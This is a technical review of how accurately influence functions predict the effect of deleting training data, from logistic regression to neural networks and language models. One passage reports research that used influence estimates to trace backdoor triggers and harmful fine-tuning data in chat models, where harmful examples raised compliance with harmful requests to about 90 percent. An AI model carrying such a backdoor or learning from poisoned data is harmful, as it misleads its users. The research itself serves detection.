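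The smooth version of a ReLU is SoftPlus, t · log(1 + exp(a/t)). *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces the ReLUs in trained networks with SoftPlus to measure how input features interact. It cites a proof that the swap barely changes a network's outputs or the input feature scores computed from first derivatives. Influence estimates also need second derivatives with respect to the parameters, which the swap can change greatly.

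Suppose a network's output is a single ReLU with input a, and the loss is ½(output − target)². If SoftPlus with t = 0.001 replaces the ReLU, the second derivative of the loss at a = 0 is about −250 for a target of 1 and about +250 for a target of −1. Smoothing the hinge loss can only add positive curvature because the hinge loss is convex, but in a network the sign depends on the errors. Smoothing can therefore make the curvature along a direction negative, which reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the estimate. The terms that smoothing adds may partly cancel across many examples and units, but the Hessian is not guaranteed to be positive definite. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits these terms, so it avoids the negative curvature they can add but also ignores the corners.

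*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports high-quality influence estimates for some ReLU networks. It notes that the points without a derivative form a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen parameters would almost never land on one. This is only partly reassuring, because training in the toy case put nine out of ten examples on the hinge loss's single such point, and the raw formula also fails for examples that are merely close to it.

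In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) use smoothing to define influence functions for ReLU networks. They study robustness, meaning how far contaminated data can distort a fit, and prove that an outlier's influence stays bounded under their training method. They don't test how accurately influence estimates predict the effect of deleting a single training example.

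*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) provides the closest thing to a guarantee. It studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in which training adjusts only the weights into that layer and a penalty keeps those weights near their random starting values. If the layer is wide enough, each weight moves so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model, for which leave-one-out retraining has an exact formula. Zhang and Zhang prove that a sufficiently wide layer brings this formula as close as desired to the true effect of retraining the network. With the other quantities in the theorem held fixed, the required width grows with the tenth power of the number of training examples, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples, but in practice far smaller networks were enough. For the 40 most influential training images,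 the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual effects of retraining rose from 0.977 at a width of 10,000 to 0.996 at 80,000 on handwritten digits, and from 0.968 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10.

These correlations are for Zhang and Zhang's formula. Koh and Liang's estimate does much worse in the same networks when the penalty is weak. The cause is high leverage, as in linear regression, and not corners, because a network this wide is nearly linear. With a weak penalty, the network fits almost every training example closely, so the estimates are close to zero even for examples whose removal would change the predictions.

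## How large is the error when the assumptions hold?

The influence estimate is very accurate for removing one example from a logistic regression with many more examples than parameters. The error grows with the share of the data removed and with the ratio of parameters to examples. Most of the error usually comes from a shortcut in the derivation, which leaves the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian. For models like logistic regression, much of this error can be corrected with little extra computation.

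### Removing one example

Koh and Liang tested the estimate by retraining their logistic regression for the ten handwritten digits. This model had an L2 penalty, so it met the derivation's assumptions. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the measured ones in size and order, and the same was true for other test images.

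Leverage helps explain this. In linear regression, the estimate falls short of the actual parameter change by a fraction exactly equal to the deleted example's leverage, and roughly the same is true of logistic regression. With 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, the average leverage here can't exceed about 0.14, and the penalty lowers it further.

Koh and Liang chose the 500 images, less than 1 percent of the training set, for their large influence estimates. The comparison could therefore have revealed images with a large estimate and a small true effect, but not images with a large true effect and a small estimate.

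### Removing a group

To estimate how removing a group of training examples would change a test loss, users add up the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on logistic regressions for five datasets, which ranged from 20,000 hospital patients with 127 inputs each to 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 inputs each. For most of the datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group in turn.

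Most of the groups were chosen to make the estimate fail. The examples in each were alike in some way, such as sharing a feature value, belonging to the same cluster or having a large estimated influence on the same test example. Removing such a group should change the model much more than removing a random one.

The estimates still ranked the groups well. Their Spearman correlation with the results of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, whether Koh and colleagues measured the model's output on a test example, the loss on that example, or the total loss on the removed examples. But the estimated effects were often far from the actual ones, and usually too small. The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. For these groups, the straight-line approximation of the test loss exaggerates the fall, as it does in linear regression, and this can outweigh the underestimate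 of the change in the parameters.

The ranking also stayed accurate for groups that the researchers had not constructed. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 paid workers, the researchers treated each worker's examples as a group. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and measured effects on test loss was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence.

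### Two parts of the error

A Newton step for a group removal uses the curvature of the remaining examples only. If T is the set of removed examples, the influence estimate of the parameter change is

(1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where the sum runs over the examples in T. The Newton step is

(1/n) (H − H_T)⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where H_T is the part of the Hessian that the removed examples contributed. Koh and colleagues use the Newton step to split the error of the estimate in two:

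retraining − estimate = (retraining − Newton step) + (Newton step − estimate).

The difference between retraining and the Newton step, the Newton error, exists only because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, so it is zero for a quadratic loss. The gap between the Newton step and the estimate comes from keeping H_T in the Hessian. When measuring a test loss, the gap also includes the error of the straight-line approximation.

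A logistic regression with a single parameter shows both parts. Suppose the training data are 100 labels, 50 of them 1 and 50 of them 0, and θ is the log-odds of a 1. The fitted value is θ̂ = 0. If we remove some of the 1s, θ changes as follows:

| Number of 1s removed | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0200 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 |
| 10 | −0.200 | −0.222 | −0.223 |
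| 25 | −0.500 | −0.667 | −0.693 |
| 40 | −0.800 | −1.333 | −1.609 |

With 10 labels removed, the gap between the estimate and the Newton step accounts for 96 percent of the estimate's error. Every label in this model contributes the same curvature, so removing 10 percent of the labels removes 10 percent of the curvature, and the estimate is 10 percent smaller than the Newton step. With 40 labels removed, the parameter moves far enough for the curvature to change noticeably, and the Newton step's own error makes up a third of the total.

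Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step came very close to retraining on most of the real datasets they checked, but its errors were larger on the hospital patient data. They did not check it on the digit or sentence-pair data, because the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of removed examples.

### When the ranking fails

No theorem guarantees the high correlations found on these datasets. Koh and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that shrink quickly as the penalty grows, the estimate understates the rise in loss on the removed examples. They prove the same for the model's output on a test example if the removed examples are all copies of one another. In both cases they bound the size of the shortfall, but the bound is loose for weak penalties like the ones they used, and the measured effects followed the estimates much more closely than the theory guarantees.

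For a group of different examples, the influence estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a linear regression has two parameters, and we remove two examples that supply 90 percent of the curvature along the first parameter and 10 percent along the second. If the estimated change in the parameters is (1, 1), the Newton step, which is exact in linear regression, divides each component by the share of curvature that remains and gives (10, 1.11). For a test input of (−1, 2), the estimated change in the model's output is +1, but the true change is −7.8.

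Koh and colleagues built a similar case with 120 synthetic training examples in 60 dimensions. They removed pairs of examples, selected the pairs for which the estimate and the Newton step differed most in direction, and solved for a test input that made the two predictions nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs. They found this failure by searching for it, so it provides little evidence of how common such failures are.

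Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the estimates can misrank groups of real images. They trained a logistic regression to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 images with 2,048 inputs each, and removed groups chosen by several methods. The relationship between estimated and true effects depended on the selection method, so a group with a larger estimate sometimes had a smaller true effect.

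Their explanation also accounts for the earlier successes. In logistic regression, the estimate for one example equals its Newton step multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. If most examples have similar leverage, the estimates are all too small by about the same factor, so their order stays the same. If one method of choosing groups selects more high-leverage examples than another, the factors differ and the order can change.

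### Why the older guarantees say little

Several papers had bounded these errors before 2026, including Giordano and colleagues' *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019), the 2019 study of groups and the work on approximate cross-validation by Wilson and colleagues. The bounds differ in detail, but Rubinstein and Hopkins show that the argument behind them is roughly the same. It uses three constants for the summed loss on the remaining examples:

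- c, the smallest curvature of that loss in any direction, anywhere in the parameter space
- M, the fastest rate at which its Hessian can change as the parameters move
- G, the size of the largest gradient of any single training example

If we remove k examples, their gradients add up to at most kG. The Newton step divides this by the curvature, so its length is at most kG/c. If the Hessian stayed constant along the step, the gradient at the end would be zero. Because the Hessian can change at rate M, the gradient there can be as large as ½M(kG/c)². Since the loss curves upward by at least c everywhere, a point with a gradient of that size is at most ½M(kG/c)²/c from the minimum. The Newton error is therefore at most

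Mk²G² / (2c³).

The bound is proportional to 1/c³, where c is the smallest curvature. One factor of 1/c comes from converting the final gradient into a distance, and the other two come from squaring the length of the step. Halving c therefore makes the bound eight times as large.

For logistic regression without a penalty, c is zero. If the model gives one label of an example the probability q, that example contributes curvature in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.00005 at q = 0.99995. Far from the fitted parameters, the model is nearly certain about almost every example, so the curvature approaches zero. Because c is zero, the bound is infinite, even if the loss is strongly curved near the minimum. Wilson and colleagues assume curvature only in a region around the retrained parameters, but someone who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know where that region is.

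An L2 penalty guarantees some curvature everywhere, but usually very little. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite a learning theory result that the best per-example penalty for test loss is of the order of d/n, for a model with d inputs and n training examples. With a penalty of this size and normally distributed inputs, the older bound on the error for k deletions is of the order of k²n/d², so it gets worse as the dataset grows. For a million examples and 100 inputs, the bound for one deletion is about 100, ignoring constants, which is ten million times the roughly 0.00001 by which the deletion typically moves the parameters.

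Loose error bounds cause a practical problem in machine unlearning, which aims to remove someone's data from a trained model without retraining it. To give a provable guarantee, unlearning methods approximate the retrained model and then add enough random noise to hide the approximation error. The amount of noise depends on the bound, so a bound far above the true error makes the model worse than it needs to be.

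### A guarantee from local curvature

In their 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the conditions on the whole parameter space with conditions near the Newton step. Their theorem needs three things:

1. Within some distance r of the end of the Newton step, the loss on the remaining examples curves upward by at least c in every direction.
2. Along the step, the Hessian changes so little that multiplying the change by the step never gives a vector longer than some number C.
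3. C/c is less than r.

The loss on the remaining examples then has a local minimum within C/c of the end of the Newton step. If the loss is convex, this is the result of retraining. (The theorem also allows the region to be an ellipsoid, which helps when the curvature differs a lot between directions.)

The proof starts with the gradient at the end of the Newton step. As in the older argument, this gradient would be zero if the Hessian stayed constant, and the second condition limits its size to C. Along any straight line from that point, which is the centre of the region, the loss at first falls at a rate of at most C. The curvature raises the slope by at least c per unit of distance, so beyond a distance of C/c the loss rises all the way to the edge of the region. The lowest point in the region therefore lies within C/c of the centre. Because it is not on the edge, it is a true local minimum.

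We can work this out for the 100 labels with ten 1s removed. There is no penalty, so the older bound is infinite. Along the Newton step of −0.222, the summed curvature of the remaining labels falls from 22.50 to 22.22. Multiplying the unrounded change by the length of the step gives C = 0.061. The curvature stays above 21.9 within a distance of 0.1 from the end of the step, so the result of retraining must be within 0.061/21.9 = 0.0028 of that point. The actual distance is 0.0009.

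None of these numbers required retraining. The second condition is also milder than earlier conditions, which limited how much the Hessian could change in every direction. The new theorem limits only the effect of that change on the step itself, which improves how the bound scales with the number of parameters.

### How the error grows

To see what the theorem implies in practice, Rubinstein and Hopkins apply it to logistic regression with independent, normally distributed inputs and no penalty. They remove k of n examples in d dimensions, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. The lengths of the errors in the parameters are then of the following order, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

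| | Random removal | Worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retraining | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² |

These are both upper and lower bounds, so they describe the errors themselves. For one deleted example, the gap between the estimate and the Newton step is on the order of d^1.5/n², and the Newton error is on the order of d/n². The gap is larger by a factor of about √d, or 10 for 100 inputs. The rates leave out logarithmic factors, so the ratio in a particular dataset could be quite different.

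The rates are easier to interpret as shares of the effect. A random removal moves the parameters by a distance of the order of √(kd)/n. Dividing the errors by this distance gives a relative error of about

(k + d)/n for the influence estimate, and √(kd)/n for the Newton step.

Here d/n is the average leverage, and k/n is the share of the data removed. In the example with 100 labels, the shortfall from the Newton step was k/n.

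For one deletion from a million examples with 100 inputs, the relative errors are about 0.01 percent for the estimate and 0.001 percent for the Newton step. The Newton step is more accurate, but the difference is hardly noticeable. This is true throughout the range that the theorem covers, because if k and d are both much smaller than √n, then (k + d)/n is much smaller than 2/√n, which is 2 percent for 10,000 examples. The experiments that found large errors went beyond this range by removing up to a quarter of the data or by using models with many inputs per example. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals still hold when k and d are a fixed fraction of n, but they have not proved it. For worst-case removals, they expect the Newton error to gain an extra term of order k²d^1.5/n³.

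Normally distributed inputs also exclude the high-leverage examples that worried Cook. When d is large, vectors drawn from such a distribution have nearly the same length, so their leverages are all close to the average. The rates therefore don't describe examples such as the four children among the hospital patients. The local theorem can still apply to them, but using it requires working out its constants for that dataset.

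### Rescaling the estimate

Each of the two shares in the relative error suggests a correction. The rescaled influence function, which Rubinstein and Hopkins introduced in 2025, corrects for leverage. It takes a separate Newton step for each removed example, as if that example were the only one removed, and adds the steps. In logistic regression, this means dividing each example's influence estimate by 1 − h before adding.

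The corrected prediction for a group is still a sum over its members, so users can find the group of a given size with the largest predicted effect by sorting the examples. Computing each example's leverage takes one product with the inverse Hessian, and users can reuse the result for every group and every test example. The correction added negligible running time in the 2025 experiments.

Those experiments used logistic regression on five main datasets:

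| Task | Examples | Inputs | Inputs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Cars or trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples at a time, in both random and structured groups, and retrained the model. In nearly every case, the rescaled predictions were close to the true effects and agreed with the full Newton step, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. The rescaled version was also accurate on the cat and dog data, where the ordinary estimate had ranked the groups wrongly, but it was less accurate on the sound data.

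The researchers varied the conditions to see when the correction matters. On film reviews with 512 inputs, the ordinary and rescaled estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than inputs. With fewer reviews, the ordinary estimate got much worse, while the rescaled one stayed fairly accurate. On the dog and fish data, the ordinary estimate was accurate only with a strong penalty. A strong penalty supplies most of the curvature, so removing examples hardly changes the Hessian and every leverage is close to zero.

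Another of their tests concerns using influence estimates to find bad data. They added one test image to the training data with the wrong label, such as a car labelled as a truck, and retrained the model. They then predicted how removing the image would change the model's output for that same image. The ordinary estimate tended to understate the change. The rescaled estimate came much closer, because dividing by 1 − h corrects for how the wrongly labelled image pulls the fit towards itself.

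Rescaling by leverage does not account for the share of the data removed. In the example with 100 labels, each label has a leverage of 0.01. When 25 of the 1s are removed, the ordinary estimate is −0.500 and the rescaled one is −0.505, while the Newton step is −0.667. In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore proposed a doubly rescaled influence function, which multiplies the rescaled sum by n/(n − k). Here that factor is 100/75. The result, −0.673, is close to the Newton step and slightly more accurate, since the true change is −0.693. For a single deletion, the extra factor is unnecessary because the rescaled estimate already equals the Newton step.

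For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the difference between the doubly rescaled version and the Newton step is at most of the same order as the Newton step's own error, for both random and worst-case removals. The same is true of the singly rescaled version for worst-case removals, but not for large random ones. They also tested random removals on film reviews and on 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 inputs each. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled version were substantially more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals. In the synthetic data, d is 512 and √n is only 256, so this result is some evidence that the rates hold beyond the range the proof covers.

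Neither correction works well for near-duplicates. Suppose the training data for a linear regression includes ten copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.09. Removing all ten takes away 90 percent of the curvature along that example's inputs, so the true change in the parameters is ten times the ordinary estimate. The rescaled version divides each copy's estimate by 0.91, as if the other nine were still there, and gives 11 percent of the true change. Multiplying by n/(n − k) barely changes the estimate if the dataset is large.

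The 2025 guarantee for rescaled estimates accounts for this by limiting the number of removals according to how much the examples overlap. With these copies in the data, it covers at most five removals. The limit is much higher when the examples overlap as little as random vectors do. For linear regression with random inputs, the guarantee allows up to about n/√d removals, whereas Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that Giordano and colleagues' bound for the ordinary estimate requires fewer than about n/d². With n = 10,000 examples and d = 400 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, those limits are 500 removals and less than one.

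Even in convex models, the 2026 rates describe only the length of the parameter error. The error for a particular test example also depends on the direction of the parameter error, since a parameter error at right angles to the test gradient barely affects the test loss. The theorems also exclude penalties with corners, such as the lasso. If the loss isn't convex but the local theorem's conditions hold, the theorem still guarantees a minimum near the Newton step, but retraining may not find it.

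## How well does it predict the retraining of neural networks?

In small neural networks, influence estimates for single deletions can agree closely with retraining, with correlations as high as 0.95. In larger networks the agreement is usually much weaker, and it depends on the network, the test example and the deleted training examples. In the most thorough single-deletion test on a language model, from 2026, the average rank correlation was about 0.4. Most other tests on language models don't compare the estimates with the effect of deleting one example.

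### Koh and Liang's small network

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested their formula on a convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters all over a picture. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. It had not converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, they removed only that image and trained for another 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured changes in test loss was 0.86.

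The result was encouraging because the network broke two of the derivation's assumptions, but almost every other choice made accurate prediction easier. The network had about half as many parameters as training images, while modern image classifiers often have hundreds of parameters per image. Its tanh units are smooth. It was small enough for conjugate gradients, a more precise solver than the random sampling that larger networks usually need. The model misclassified the test image, so the loss on that image had a large gradient and deletions could change it noticeably. Warm-start retraining also helped, since 30,000 extra steps (6 percent of the original training) are unlikely to take the parameters to a different valley of the loss surface.

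Choosing the 100 most influential images can by itself raise the correlation between predicted and measured effects. Suppose 50 of the images are helpful, with predicted and measured effects scattered around +1, and 50 are harmful, with both scattered around −1. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.4 and, within each group, the predictions are unrelated to the measured effects, the Pearson correlation is still 0.86. Koh and Liang's estimates may have been much better than this, but the coefficient alone doesn't rule out such a case.

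### Larger image classifiers

Three years later, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested whether the result held for other networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, they applied Koh and Liang's procedure, including warm-start retraining, to a series of larger networks.

They began with a network that had one hidden layer of five units, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. They could invert its Hessian exactly, so an approximate solver couldn't cause any disagreement between the estimates and retraining. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the two on the most influential sixth of the training flowers. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed a damping of 0.001, and the predicted parameter changes were much further from those that retraining produced.

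The Spearman correlation also fell as the network grew. It dropped from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, and it fell as they added layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and they suggested that this increase in curvature partly explained the decline.

Next they repeated Koh and Liang's MNIST experiment with a similar small network, but with several test images and a second set of deletions. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimates were again good if the network had weight decay, although the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 for one test image to 0.38 for another. For 100 training images around the 30th percentile of estimated influence, the agreement was much worse. Some of that drop is expected because these images had very similar estimates, so even small errors would change their order. Still, a high correlation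 for the most influential images is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the rest.

Basu and colleagues then moved to standard architectures, trained on the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each network they chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and deleted the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on each. Retraining lasted 6 percent of the original number of steps. These are the Pearson correlations, with the networks listed roughly from smallest to deepest:

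| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
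| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The estimate predicted the results of retraining well for the small network on both test images. For LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, it did well only on high-loss test images, and even there the Spearman correlation on MNIST was 0.51. For the deeper networks, it did poorly on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because the CIFAR-10 networks had less spare capacity for their task.

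The differences among the deeper networks are hard to interpret because each correlation comes from only 40 deletions. If those 40 images were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.51 for ResNet-50's 0.24 on MNIST and from about 0.17 to 0.67 for its 0.46 on CIFAR-10, so the two intervals would overlap a great deal. The gap between 0.24 and the small network's 0.95 is far too large to be sampling error, though it may partly reflect the choice of test image.

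Weight decay improved the estimates less reliably than the Iris result suggested. It raised the correlation in most of the MNIST networks, but VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10. Increasing weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 in one test on a deeper network, but in the small MNIST network the correlations began to fall once weight decay passed 0.01.

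The scores were lower still on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For a ResNet-18 and several test images, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation 0.11. A similar test of the small MNIST network, with eight test images from across the range of losses, gave 0.91 and 0.78. (On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were themselves very noisy.)

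Some of the error in the large networks probably came from the solver. Basu and colleagues used LiSSA, which relies on random sampling, for those networks. On Iris, LiSSA's estimates agreed slightly less well with retraining than exact ones did, especially in deeper networks. Wang and colleagues' gains from a more accurate solver make this explanation more plausible, though they tested removing large groups, not single images. Solver error can't explain the decline with width on Iris, because the Hessian there was exact.

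### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and only partly reproduced the results. They ran each configuration 50 times, varying the width of a one-layer network and then the depth of a network with five units per layer. They found no statistically significant effect of either on the Spearman correlation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with width and depth, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the correlation didn't fall as it grew. Epifano and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of repeated runs and statistical tests in the earlier experiments.

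Their replication, however, differed from the original in important ways. They deleted the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, not those with the largest estimated influence. They also calculated influence for the last layer only, and retrained only that layer. When the earlier layers are frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, so its loss is convex. With five units per layer and three types of flower, that layer has 15 weights at any network depth, so there is little reason to expect depth to harm the estimates here. The experiment shows that a single run on a tiny dataset is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that depth is harmless when every layer can change.

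On larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues got much the same results as Basu and colleagues. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, deleted the 40 most influential images, and repeated each experiment ten times. The Spearman correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST, and it dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew.

They nevertheless blame the validation procedure, for two reasons. The first is its use of Spearman correlation. They show two sets of estimates that both score about 0.85, although one follows the measured changes closely apart from scale and the other clearly doesn't. This is a fair reason to distrust high scores, because estimates can be ranked well and still be far off in size. But it doesn't explain why the larger networks scored low, since a low Spearman correlation means that the order is wrong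 too.

Epifano and colleagues also object to warm-start retraining, and this objection could explain the low scores. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly to a new value on Iris but jumped around on MNIST. They take this as a sign that the MNIST networks' parameters had left the minimum where they started. If so, the measured change depends on where the parameters went as well as on the deleted image. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations whether they used warm-start retraining or retrained from scratch, but Epifano and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the two to be equivalent for large datasets.

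Epifano and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show influence estimates to be uninformative, though they say they could not establish exactly where or why the procedures fail. Their argument provides no evidence that the estimates are accurate, so there is still no reason to trust them to predict the results of retraining large networks, whether the problem is the formula or the unpredictability of retraining. Bae and colleagues had offered another explanation in 2022, that the formula approximates something other than retraining.

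### Tests that look for expected examples

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence estimates to far larger networks, language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the EK-FAC approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues describe their evidence about what the estimates pick up as qualitative. The estimates seemed to pick up mainly surface features of the text, with more abstract connections appearing in larger models. Reading the top-ranked training passages can show whether they look relevant, but not whether the model would have behaved differently had it been trained without them.

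Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, replaced this reading with scores. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For each test prompt they decided in advance which kind of training example ought to be influential, then checked whether the top-ranked example was of that kind. They set three tasks:

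- finding harmful training examples behind a harmful answer
- matching a prompt to training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or type of sum
- finding training examples that contained the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave

They compared influence estimates from LiSSA and from DataInf, a method designed for LoRA, with a simpler method called RepSim. It ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the prompt. For Llama 2, the top-ranked example was of the expected kind in these percentages of cases:

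| Task | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples harmful | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples harmful | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion (5 classes) | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same grammatical transformation (10 classes) | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Same type of sum (10 classes) | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Same backdoor trigger, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
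| Same backdoor trigger, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

In the second row, picking a training example at random would succeed 8 percent of the time, so DataInf did no better than chance and LiSSA did much worse. For Mistral, the corresponding scores were 21.2 percent for LiSSA, 10.0 percent for DataInf and 96.0 percent for RepSim. Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings.

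None of these experiments measured leave-one-out retraining. The harmful-data task comes closest, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with and without 20 harmful examples. The model trained on only benign data complied with 0.48 percent of harmful requests, and the model trained on the mixed data complied with about 90 percent. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, but deleting one might change very little while the other 19 remain, so an accurate estimate of that deletion's effect could be small.

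Assuming that the expected examples are the influential ones is even less justified for the emotion and grammar tasks. Koh and Liang's classifier was already a counterexample, since some training images of 7s made it worse at recognising another 7. A test that scores methods on finding examples of the same kind also favours RepSim, which measures similarity.

Li and colleagues combined the top-ranked examples for all the test prompts into a smaller dataset and fine-tuned the models on that alone. For emotions and grammar, the datasets chosen by RepSim gave better models than those chosen by influence estimates. For sums, all the methods did about as well as training on the full dataset. This tests how useful the chosen examples are together, which may depend on how well they cover the different classes. It doesn't test how much the original model depended on each of them.

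Their scores are also weak evidence about the inverse Hessian. LiSSA's results were nearly always within a percentage point of those from a method that omitted the Hessian and took only the dot product of the gradients. Li and colleagues think damping made the inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. If so, the experiments mostly tested gradient similarity.

A 2026 comparison gives a direct reason not to equate relevance with influence. In *LoRIF*, which introduces a gradient compression method of the same name, researchers retrieved the top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 prompts to OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. A second language model graded each example's relevance from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured the tail-patch score, which is how much one extra training step on the retrieved examples raises the probability of the target answer. LoGRA in the table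 is an earlier influence method that compresses gradients less.

| Measure | RepSim | LoGRA | LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance grade | 2.83 | 2.49 | 3.04 |
| Tail-patch score | 0.144 | 0.546 | 0.986 |

RepSim found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but training on them had only about a quarter of the effect. The tail-patch score, which measures this effect, is biased toward influence methods. To first order, one plain gradient step on an example lowers the loss on the answer in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, and influence methods are built from such products. Adding a step at the end of training also differs from deleting an example at the start.

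### Deleting single examples from a language model

Testing the effect of a single deletion by retraining a language model requires a way to deal with noise, because removing one example among thousands changes the loss much less than a new random seed can. Large datasets are therefore hard to test on, even though a first-order approximation should become more accurate as each example's share of the data shrinks.

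*LoRIF* reports such a test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, using a small training set of 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. The researchers chose 50 of these sequences at random before calculating any influence estimates. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models, each with a different one of the chosen sequences missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They averaged over the seeds to reduce noise, following Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

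Within each seed, all the runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Deleting a sequence left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight, so the later batches stayed the same. For each of 487 test passages, the researchers averaged the change in loss and the influence estimates over the 50 seeds, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages across the 50 deletions.

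| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

If the effects follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.40 would mean that the estimates put two randomly chosen examples in the right order about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimates are therefore informative about single deletions in a network with tens of thousands of times as many parameters as Koh and Liang's, but they are too unreliable to support a claim about any particular pair of examples.

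The test was harder than the earlier ones because most of the random 50 probably had small effects, whereas Koh and Liang deleted the examples with the largest estimates, as did Basu and colleagues. It was also easier in one way, because averaging the estimates over 50 trained models removes some of their noise as well, and most users have only one model. Both methods also used compressed gradients and a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore combines errors in the formula, errors in these approximations and whatever noise remained after 50 seeds, and the published figures don't separate them.

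The dataset was also tiny by the standards of language models. In pretraining, where a model learns from billions of examples, even one clean measurement takes a lot of work. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes a pair of pretraining runs that differed only in one row of one batch, a passage of 194 tokens. The researchers confirmed that the two models were bit-for-bit identical at step 199, before the passage was introduced, and kept the training deterministic afterwards, so any later difference must come from that passage. Researchers could test influence estimates against measurements like this.

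### Deleting groups

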